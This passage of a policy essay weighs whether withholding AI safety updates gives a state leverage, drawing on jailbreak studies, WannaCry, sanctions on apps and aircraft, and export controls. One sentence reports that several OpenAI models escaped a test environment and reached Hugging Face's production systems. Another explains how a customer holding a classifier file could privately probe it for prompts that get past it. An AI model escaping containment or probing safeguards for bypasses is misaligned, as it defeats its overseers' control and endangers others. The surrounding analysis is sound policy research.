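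The figure of 24 is also too high for many deployers. Jailbreaks overlap, and if half of the 24 are variants of the other half, fixing 12 would fix them all. If the deployer's own filter stops three quarters of those 12, three remain. Three quarters may be optimistic, because the deployer would have to build the filter without the supplier's records of attacks.

The number of attackers matters at least as much. Suppose one user in 10,000 tries a jailbreak in a given month. A public chatbot with a million users would face about 100 such users a month, while a model on an isolated network with ten users would face one about every 80 years. Vetting those ten users should make attempts even rarer. Instructions hidden in outside documents would still be a danger.

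### Old models under attack

Tests of successive models broadly support the idea that older ones are easier to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family.

But the improvement is not steady. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, using a program that evolves new attacks. The attacks drew harmful content from Gemma 2 in 19.0 percent of attempts, from Gemma 3 in 33.7 percent and from Gemma 4 in 12.3 percent. A deployer stuck on Gemma 2 might therefore have been safer for a while than one that moved to Gemma 3. The researchers repeated the test only three times for each model, too few to be sure how the models rank.

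*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar setback in the code that models write. For the Chinese model families Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between writing code that works and writing code that is also secure widened in a middle release, then narrowed in the newest. The setback appeared when each model had 50 attempts at a task but not when it had one. Missing a single update may therefore do a deployer no harm, or even help, but missing several years of updates is riskier.

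In the Gemma tests, attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time. So once other customers have moved to a new model, most jailbreaks written for it may fail on the old one. At 7.9 percent, only about two of the 24 jailbreaks in the example above would work.

I would not rely much on this. The Gemma researchers transferred particular prompts, while *JailMeter* tested general methods, which an attacker can apply from scratch to any model. Someone who wants to break into a ministry's old model will work on that model directly, and it won't change in the meantime.

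### Phones and websites under sanctions

Iranian iPhone users cannot officially open an App Store account because of American sanctions and Apple's own rules, and Iran's government heavily censors the internet. Many therefore get their apps from unofficial stores. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) followed three of these stores from April to October 2025 and collected 1,767 apps.

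In the two larger stores, about 80 percent of the apps received no update during those months. More than half of these apps were over four months behind the official version in one store, and over 13 months behind in the other. In both stores, a tenth were more than four years behind. When the stores updated an app, they usually did so within a week, but WhatsApp was at times more than 70 days late, even though an American licence permits the export of messaging software to Iran.

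The unofficial stores also created a new danger. More than 180 of their apps contained code libraries associated with piracy, and users could not easily tell what else had been changed. An AI deployer that got repaired weights through an intermediary would have the same problem, and tampering with weights is harder to detect than tampering with an app.

Khanlari and Rahmati measured delays rather than break-ins, so their work is good evidence that people install updates late but only weak evidence of the resulting harm. It also cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of Iranian censorship.

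People under sanctions often don't know why something has stopped working. *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,093 website addresses from a connection in Cuba, which has been under an American embargo since the 1960s. Of these, 546 blocked Cuban users, and 88 percent of those gave no useful explanation. A ministry that received only an error message when trying to download a classifier might spend weeks looking for a fault in its own network.

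People also find ways around cut-offs. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (2024) examined 156,493 user profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found that people in sanctioned places managed to stay active. But such workarounds would not help a customer whose supplier runs the classifier on its own servers, because the customer would have nothing to download.

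### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry began spreading between Windows computers around the world, locking files and demanding a ransom. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier for the versions of Windows it still supported. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003, and only organisations paying for "custom support" could get fixes for them. As the attack spread, Microsoft released the fix for these old systems to everyone, which its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls a "highly unusual step".

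Microsoft had written that fix well before the attack. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) reports that the company built the Windows XP version in February. eTeknix's *Did Microsoft Write XP Patch Months Before WannaCry?* gives the files' dates as 11 to 17 February. Microsoft therefore withheld the fix from the general public for about three months, with payment as the condition for getting it.

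News reports sometimes exaggerated how many Windows users went without Microsoft's free fix in March 2017. Inquirer's *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017), based on a Financial Times story, said that only Windows 10 users received it, but Microsoft also sent it to users of Windows Vista, 7 and 8.1, among others.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared daily activity at the 34 English hospital trusts with infected computers against activity at other trusts, allowing for weekdays, holidays and ordinary differences between hospitals. Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients during the week of the attack and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The researchers found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, though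 they call mortality a crude measure of harm.

According to a government audit that Ghafur and colleagues cite, none of the NHS organisations affected by WannaCry had installed the update that the health service's own technology agency had told them to install. Microsoft's policy on old systems was therefore at most a secondary cause of the harm to hospitals. WannaCry shows how much damage an unrepaired flaw can do, but it is poor evidence of what a supplier can achieve by withholding the repair.

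The harm also spread to other hospitals, which had to take extra patients when five infected trusts diverted ambulances. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* similarly found that an attack on one American healthcare organisation coincided with disruption at its neighbours.

The harm from a missing AI fix should usually build up more slowly than the damage from WannaCry. WannaCry copied itself from computer to computer, so one flaw led to damage in many countries within hours, whereas a jailbreak normally does nothing until somebody uses it on a particular model. Most of the harm will depend on what private data the model can reach and what actions it can take. Harm could build up faster if hidden instructions spread among agents that read and answer one another's messages.

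Updates may matter less than WannaCry suggests. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) points out that many updates fix no security flaw and that installing them often breaks something. It concludes that a defender can reasonably wait to update unless someone has disclosed a vulnerability. On that view, a deployer could miss most updates without much risk, but would badly need the few that repair publicly known jailbreaks. A government that wanted to cause harm would only have to withhold those.

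### Aircraft without their manufacturers

Aviation is an example of slower decline. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support to Russian airlines, which carried most of their passengers on Western aircraft. Bermuda, which had registered hundreds of these planes, suspended their airworthiness certificates because it could no longer check that they were safe. Russia put them on its own register and kept them flying, partly by taking parts from other aircraft and buying them through intermediaries. In September 2023, a Ural Airlines Airbus with a hydraulic fault landed in a Siberian field, and everyone survived. It is unclear whether sanctions contributed to the fault.

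Iranian airlines have had trouble getting Western aircraft and parts for decades. A 2005 report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, warned that American sanctions were endangering passengers. Iranian airlines also used Soviet-designed aircraft, including a Caspian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 that crashed in July 2009, killing all 168 people on board. Sanctions on Boeing parts did not cause that crash, and Iran's accident record has other causes too, but part of the risk of losing a supplier comes from relying on its replacement.

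A model does not wear out as an engine does, so it needs no spare parts to stay as it was. But a ministry cut off from AI safety updates might lose both the fixes and the warnings that they are needed. Airlines under sanctions still have access to such warnings because Western aviation regulators publish their safety orders. An airline can read that a part is dangerous and ground the plane if it can't replace the part.

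### Changing to a model with weaker safeguards

A government that lost American updates might turn to a Chinese open-weight model, which no foreign supplier could take back. Some of these models are now viable alternatives. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best of them can do most of what Fable 5 does.

In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. In one test, the model had to write working exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. In another, it attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

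The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders and its designers had built in a way to enter, so even a complete success there does not mean a model could break into a well-run ministry.

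The results also do not compare safeguards directly. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are normally on for customers, to measure the most those models could do. For Kimi K3, the results show that somebody who installs it without adding a classifier should not expect it to refuse.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since responded to fears about hacking by reducing the offensive abilities of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. But the new model is much stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in tests on three new simulated networks with better security.

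If a tax office replaced its American chatbot with Kimi K3 and added no safeguards, its own records might be no less safe than before. But people outside the office would be at greater risk, because attackers could use the chatbot for free help with hacking. A state that cuts off updates to reduce a danger could make that danger worse, and some of the victims might be its own citizens.

### Losing a model used for defence

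Some deployers use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. For them, losing the model leaves other systems less protected than they would have been, though the loss creates no new danger in itself.

The German Marshall Fund says AI tools for finding vulnerabilities greatly help defenders, provided that access is reliable. It says the average time to repair a flaw fell by roughly 47 percent in 2025, as AI scanning became widespread. Other factors may have contributed, but if AI caused much of the drop, even the few weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 would have left some flaws open longer.

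Woodward and Rogoyski are more cautious and consider losing access to frontier models a future danger rather than an immediate one, because basic failures such as unpatched systems and default passwords still account for most successful break-ins. For example, a hospital that has not installed last year's Windows fixes needs those more urgently than it needs access to Mythos.

Open-weight models can fill part of the gap. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, which took considerable effort. So a defender without the best American model still has useful tools, though this was one incident at a company with unusual AI expertise.

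Going without safety updates would do a defensive team little harm. Its members are usually trusted specialists with no reason to jailbreak their own tool, and a new classifier may get in their way, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 did when it blocked harmless coding requests more often. Being stuck with an old model while attackers used newer ones would harm the team far more.

### Whether to keep running, switch or shut down

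A deployer that stops receiving fixes can keep using the model, replace it or turn it off. The default is to keep using it, because nothing visibly breaks. Even when something does break, many people are slow to act.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what programmers did when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Kim matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub to official retirements, then had two people check a sample of 300 to correct for false matches. An estimated 82 percent of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, and the median delay was 39 days. Some applications failed without an error message, including one for identifying breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

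Longer notice helped projects move on time. When OpenAI gave a year's warning for one of its services, 13 percent of projects moved late, compared with 89 percent for Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice. In a political dispute, updates may stop without notice.

Many of these projects were small, and some were probably no longer in use, so a ministry would presumably react faster, but it would also have a harder job. Most projects that named a new model chose the retiring company's own successor, which a deployer in a political dispute might not be able to get. Only about 8 percent switched to another company's model. Simple applications typically needed about six new lines of code, while those built on a specially trained model needed nearly 700. A ministry would also have to test the new model's safeguards and perhaps hold a public tender.

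Shutting down a model removes the risk of a jailbreak but disrupts the services that rely on it. The figures from the English hospitals mostly measure this kind of disruption, since patients lost appointments because computers stopped working. A ministry can turn off a chatbot that explains parking permits and ask people to telephone instead. It should probably do so if the chatbot can also reach their personal records and a published jailbreak exposes them. An ambulance service that uses AI to assign vehicles might reasonably keep an unrepaired model running for months, with fewer users and no access to outside documents, while it prepares a replacement.

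## Whether the threat works as leverage

The last of the five premises is that a government denied safety updates would give in to the other side's demands. It may suffer from missing the updates and still refuse. Economists and political scientists have long studied whether embargoes and bombing campaigns make governments give in, and most of their reasoning also applies to withheld updates.

### Dependence, hubs and promises

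In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power over its partners because the country can threaten to stop trading. The threat is strongest when the partner would struggle to replace the goods and the country making the threat would lose little by ending the sales. Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

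That ranking probably does not hold for AI updates, because Beijing would find it hard to single out one user of an open-weight model, while American companies host most of the leading American models themselves.

Hirschman was mainly concerned with pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look instead at worldwide networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic institutions that can give orders to the hub's owners. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for transfers. They argue that the United States could only watch internet communications, because it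 had no institutions for cutting other states out. Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that it does have such institutions for AI, at least until a court rules otherwise.

Farrell and Newman were answering Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to develop several hubs and the imbalances between states to shrink over time. Which side is right about AI depends on how quickly other suppliers catch up.

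In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which warns someone not to act, from "compellence", which makes someone act. Demanding that a country drop a tariff in return for a safety classifier is compellence, which Schelling thought was harder than deterrence. The side making the threat has to say how much it wants and by when, and the deadline must give the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand.

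It also has to promise credibly that the pressure will end if the target complies, since "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A target told to retreat a mile has to believe that nobody will then demand a second mile. Schelling thought such promises were hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word.

### A test for yielding

Four quantities are enough for a simple test:

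- L is what the target would lose by going without updates.
- C is what it would cost the target to concede.
- p is the chance that it loses the updates if it refuses.
- q is the chance that it loses them even if it concedes.

A target that refuses can expect to lose pL. A target that concedes pays C for certain and can still expect to lose qL. Conceding is therefore the better choice only if C + qL is less than pL, which is the same as:

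(p − q)L > C

Suppose that conceding costs 40 and that a target which refuses has a 60 percent chance of losing its updates.

| L | q | (p − q)L | What the target does when C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 50 | Yields |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | Refuses |
| 60 | 0.1 | 30 | Refuses |

With L at 100, the target changes its mind when q reaches 0.2. The threat is just as severe when q is 0.3 as when it is 0.1, but the accompanying promise is worth less. A substitute that removes 40 percent of the loss has the same effect as the less reliable promise.

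A supplier state can improve its chances by stopping the updates first and negotiating afterwards. If the target is certain to go without updates until it concedes, p is 1, and even at q = 0.3 conceding is worth 70. But determination doesn't help once L falls below C, because p − q can never be more than 1. For example, a target that would lose 35 by going without updates will not give up 40 to keep them.

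No government works this out with real numbers, and C includes things that are hard to measure, such as looking weak at home. The test still helps show what an action changes. When Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. This helped it keep control of Anthropic's customers, but also raised q for any country thinking of giving something up to get on the list.

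### Withheld updates against an access cut-off

A deployer that loses its updates can keep the model, switch to another or shut it down. It will choose whichever option harms it least, so L is the loss from that option, not the damage that an unrepaired model might do. A deployer that loses access altogether can only switch or do without. As long as a deployer that loses only its updates knows what is happening, it should therefore never be worse off than one that loses the whole service.

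A deployer that doesn't know a safety fix is being withheld may suffer more than one whose system stops working, because it keeps trusting a broken safeguard. Withholding is therefore most dangerous to the deployer when it is secret, but secret withholding cannot be used to win a concession.

Cutting off access to a model is also a stronger threat than withholding safety updates because it disrupts work the same day. Without updates, the deployer can look for a replacement while the old model still works.

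Suppose a serious breach would cost a ministry 500, and going without fixes raises the chance of one by 10 percentage points a year. That adds an expected loss of 50 a year, or about 4 a month. If the ministry needs six months to replace the model, it expects to lose about 25 in the meantime, plus the cost of replacing it. It should therefore refuse a demand that costs 40 if it can replace the model for less than 15, even if the threat is certain to be carried out.

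A supplier cannot cut off an isolated deployment, so its only possible leverage over the deployer is to withhold updates.

### Why missing fixes make a poor threat

A finance minister can see what a tariff costs, but the harm from a missing classifier would build up slowly and be hard to see, and it may never happen. Ministers who expect to leave office within two years may reasonably bet that a breach will happen after they leave or not at all.

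Going without some fixes can do harm quickly, however. The AI research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at costs of around $1,000. A deployer that went without fixes for the ordinary software around its model could be exposed to attack within days.

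Much of the harm would fall on people with no say in the dispute, such as citizens whose records leak. A government that cares little about them will not concede much for their sake. One that cares a lot may concede, but if it tells voters that a foreign power is putting their data at risk, conceding becomes politically harder.

Attackers could also use the unrepaired model against the country that withheld the fix. The target would know that officials there understood this risk, and might conclude that they would send the most urgent fixes anyway, which lowers p.

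If a government won a concession this way, the supplier would bear much of the cost. Every foreign customer would learn that updates come with political conditions, and some would leave. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA after the June 2026 order, thought the sudden controls had damaged American companies' brands in ways that would be difficult to repair. The supplier is therefore likely to lobby or sue, which also makes the threat less certain.

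Allied governments have ways to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that much of the world's capacity for testing AI is in Britain. If Washington withheld fixes from Britain, British testers might stop probing American models for weaknesses before release, which would make those models less safe for Americans too.

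### What a supplier state might like about it

Governments might still choose this threat because it costs suppliers little, since customers stay and keep paying. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies draw a growing share of their revenue from abroad, which makes cutting off foreign users commercially unattractive. A supplier that would fight an order to close a country's accounts might not fight an order to delay an update by a month. This makes the threat easier to carry out, which raises p.

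A supplier state that withholds fixes can also keep observing the customer. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, explains that if a national oil company uses a hosted model to plan its trading, its questions reveal production forecasts and hedging strategies. The analysis adds that American courts can demand records held by an American operator even when the servers are abroad. The supplier would lose this view of the customer, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon, if it closed the chokepoint by cutting off access.

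A government can also adjust how much it withholds, from one classifier to all of them, and for how long, from a week to a year. Schelling compares this kind of pressure to a driver who creeps towards a car blocking his way and nudges its fender. He can keep going if the other car moves, or stop after breaking a few lights. If he makes the nudge look accidental, he may not lose face when it fails. Because updates arrive as a series, a supplier state can also stop them again if the target breaks its promise. This makes withholding suitable for demands that take months to fulfil.

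Deniability helps both sides avoid public embarrassment. An official can state the demand privately while the company blames its release schedule, and the target can give way without the public knowing. But a government cannot publicly promise to stop doing something it denies doing, so if the updates stop again after the concession, the target can't show that anyone broke an agreement. Deniability therefore lowers C but raises q, and which effect is larger depends on how far the two governments trust each other.

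Delaying a software update requires little sacrifice from the government making the threat, so it does little to show that the government cares about the outcome. The target may therefore decide to wait and see.

### How targets have responded

The older disputes mostly fit the test, but almost any outcome could be made to fit because nobody measured L or C beforehand. Ukraine yielded to American pressure for a ceasefire but not for territory, which would have been a far greater loss. Turkey kept its Russian missiles and lost the F-35 as a result, but it ratified Sweden's entry into NATO before the United States approved its F-16 purchase. Venezuela refused to change its foreign policy to get spare parts.

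In the two cases where the target conceded, it received the reward within days. Prompt delivery makes the next promise easier to believe, but it cannot show what the targets believed beforehand.

The American restriction on chip-design software in 2025 also ended in an agreement, but each side had been withholding something the other needed. The case is better evidence for Hirschman's point about mutual dependence than for any claim that withholding patches works as leverage.

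Withholding updates did not win a concession on its own in any of these disputes. Where the target gave way, it stood to lose much more than updates, including weapons, new aircraft or the software itself. Successes may be harder to find than failures, because a government that quietly changes its policy to keep its updates has good reason not to announce it, and the supplier state has no reason to announce it either. The known cases may therefore make the threat look weaker than it is.

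### What the United Arab Emirates agreed to

Woodward and Rogoyski's "alignment diplomacy", in which a supplier state rewards countries for siding with it by giving them access to AI, has one well-documented example. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted advanced American chips, but its access had been limited under President Biden because of its ties with China, its largest trading partner. The UAE made concessions over about two years.

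In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the UAE's main AI company. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the conditions included ending G42's partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms. An agreement involving the US and UAE governments set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection.

A wider deal followed in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised American help with a planned five-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer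 to American ones and to stop American technology from leaking to others. According to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Emirati organisations that receive the technology accept regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments.

G42 is also testing a system that lets American partners see in real time how its American chips are being used, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain project. By May the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, and in July Washington moved the UAE into a more trusted category for export licences.

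This is fairly strong evidence that a government will change its technology policy for access to American AI. The case fits the test well because the UAE had no equal substitute for the chips (a high L) and Washington eventually delivered them (a low q). Monitoring also helped, because it let American officials check that the UAE was keeping its side of the deal. But the UAE gave up Huawei to gain a data centre cluster and entry to a whole industry, and the published terms do not make safety updates depend on its conduct. A government in its position might give up very little for a safety classifier alone.

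Washington got less from Saudi Arabia than from the UAE. Saudi Arabia has kept Huawei in its 5G networks despite American pressure since 2019, and it has still received approval for AI chips, with security and reporting requirements attached. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* raises the possibility that the size of the US-Saudi relationship makes tougher conditions politically difficult.

The UAE has not relied solely on Washington either. An Abu Dhabi fund has invested in the French AI company Mistral, and an Emirati university built a reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen, although Al Otaiba says, "We are not hedging." Further concessions may also have become harder to obtain since Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that advisers to Gulf governments now ask whether alignment with the United States protected them or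 made them a target.

### Whether buyers turn to China

Critics of the June 2026 order argue that such controls drive customers to Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. The day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, a Chinese model. A Japanese company, Sakana, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lewis thinks European and Asian buyers will look for a steadier supplier and that China will be the only one they find.

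The evidence for an actual shift is weaker than the evidence for the advertising. Large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had its model nearly ready before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise probably had other causes, since the figures were already available less than three weeks after the order. Price is an obvious one, and AI Frontiers observes that many buyers choose cheaper Chinese models because they are good enough.

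A buyer who has already switched away from American AI because of price has less to fear from American threats. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to the American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed as knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software. By 2000 the United States had largely dropped the controls.

How much a substitute lowers L depends partly on how good it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka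 notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but a foreign ministry could not have used those.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can handle, and that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that take a person under eight hours.

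These gaps limit how long a supplier state can use updates as leverage, because a model that gets no updates does not improve while open-weight models do. If the gaps hold, a ministry left with today's best closed model could download an equally capable open-weight model in about three months, or a little over six months for cyber work. A ministry that refuses Chinese models would have to wait about six months for an American one like Ergo.

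The ministry needs more than a capable model, though. A new open-weight model may have weaker safeguards, so the ministry would have to add its own. It would also have to find enough computers to run the model, which would be hard for one as large as Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters. And either the Chinese or the US government could stop its own developers from publishing new versions. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

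For everyday government work, a country would probably find these costs easier to bear than a serious political concession, so withholding updates would be more likely to lose the supplier a customer than to change the country's policy. The threat is more likely to work against an isolated military or intelligence system that took a year to approve, because its owners cannot replace it in three months. Even then, the demand would have to be small, and the owners would have to believe that the next update would come without another demand.

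## Whether safety updates should be exempt from political conditions

Governments usually exempt food and medicine from their sanctions, because a dispute between states should not cost ordinary people their health. Similar reasoning may apply to AI safety updates. If withholding them rarely wins a concession, a government also gives up little by promising not to do it. The argument for an exemption has three premises and a conclusion:

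1. Unsafe AI harms people who have no part in the dispute.
2. A supplier can deliver a fix without delivering new capability.
3. The fix does not materially help an adversary.
4. Governments should therefore let fixes through even to countries under sanctions.

### Harm to people outside the dispute

An unrepaired model can help people attack computers abroad. But strong open-weight models are free to download, so repairing a foreign ministry's chatbot would remove only one of many sources of help with hacking.

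The premise is stronger for a model that can reach private data or control equipment. A visa office's model may have access to the passports and bank statements of applicants from dozens of countries, which an attacker could not get from a downloadable model. A supplier state could blame the office for any leak because the office is free to turn its model off, and that may be fair, but the applicants whose data leaked would have had no control over that decision.

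### Whether a fix can come without new capability

American export law already treats fixes as a separate category. *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lists "software updates (bug fixes)" among the exports allowed under a standing exception. The update may only correct errors in software that the customer lawfully received, and it must not enhance what the software can do. The exception does not normally apply to companies on the Entity List, so Huawei needed a special licence for patches.

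This test suits ordinary software, where a programmer can point to the changed lines and explain them, but nobody can read a retrained model's weights that way.

A safety classifier comes closest to passing the test, since it can only block requests or let them through. But a better classifier may let more through. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier, the model gained no new knowledge, yet customers could use much more of the knowledge it already had. A strict official might count that wider access as an enhancement.

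A classifier can also reveal how the safeguards work. A supplier that hosts the classifier can ban people who probe it, but a customer who holds the file can privately try millions of prompts until some get past, then use those prompts against everyone else who relies on the same classifier. The supplier could train a separate classifier for customers it distrusts, though it has little commercial reason to pay for that.

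New weights are much harder to exempt because they usually combine safety improvements with capability improvements. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This method can make a model safer, but it also improves the model's performance.

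A supplier could instead train the old model further, solely to make it refuse more requests, then check that its scores on other tasks had not risen. Software companies do something similar when they patch old versions for paying customers, as Microsoft did with Windows XP. This is possible in principle for AI, but the extra training may disrupt other behaviour, and someone would have to test a model that most customers had abandoned.

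Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared tools. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on infrastructure or model evaluation.

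Evaluations are difficult partly because testers need techniques for getting a model to do its best. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some models. A detailed jailbreak report raises a similar problem, since it explains how to get more out of a model than its supplier intended. However, Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating on tests of monitoring and control systems is less risky than cooperating on tests of the models themselves, a view that favours sharing work on classifiers.

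They were writing about joint research rather than the supply of finished fixes. Applied to safety updates, their risks suggest roughly this:

| Update | New capability for the recipient | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General warning about a flaw | None | That other users of the model may have the same flaw |
| Working jailbreak prompt | Access to abilities that the safeguards were blocking | How to attack other customers |
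| Retrained classifier | None in the model, though users may get more answers | What the supplier blocks, if the recipient holds the file |
| New weights | Usually some | Most of what the supplier has taught the model, including its refusals |

The premise therefore holds for general warnings, mostly holds for classifiers, and is usually false for new weights. This makes it hardest to exempt updates to isolated deployments like Claude Gov, which depend on new weights for nearly all their repairs.

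### When the deployer is an army

A fix that makes a targeting system more reliable also makes it more useful. Suppose an army's system picks out 1,000 vehicles for attack, 100 of them civilian, and an update cuts the errors to 20 in every 1,000. If the army still attacks 1,000 vehicles, it hits 80 fewer civilian ones.

But commanders may use the system more once they trust it. If it hits 5,000 vehicles, 100 will again be civilian, and 4,900 will be military, up from 900. No supplier government will treat the update as humanitarian aid if those military vehicles belong to its ally.

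A defender of the exemption could narrow it to fixes that stop a weapon from acting without its owner's permission. This would cover a classifier that catches hidden instructions in an intercepted message, but not better recognition of trucks. Even these fixes help the army that receives them somewhat, because it can safely use the system in more places. The supplier state might also prefer to leave a flaw unfixed so that it can exploit it. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about and kept for its own use.

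So the third premise fails for most fixes to military systems, but it holds where a malfunction would endanger the supplier state itself, as it could with nuclear weapons.

### Sharing nuclear locks with rivals

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

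RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. It warns against improving China's AI in the process, and suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters. This advice favours sharing warnings about safety problems over sharing the updates that fix them.

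The locks are an imperfect precedent for safety updates because the United States shared an idea, which Soviet engineers could use to build their own version without depending on American deliveries or trusting American parts. Pakistan's position was closer to that of an AI customer. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had decided, for legal reasons, not to share the locks with Pakistan, and that Pakistani officials had suspected American devices might contain a secret kill switch.

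A shared interest in safety does not protect cooperation from politics. The United States and China began working together on nuclear science soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, and later on civil nuclear safety and security (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). In 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that helped organise an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre that July. If the two governments cannot keep talking about guarding nuclear material, a promise to keep exchanging AI safety updates might not last long either.

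### Existing exemptions from sanctions

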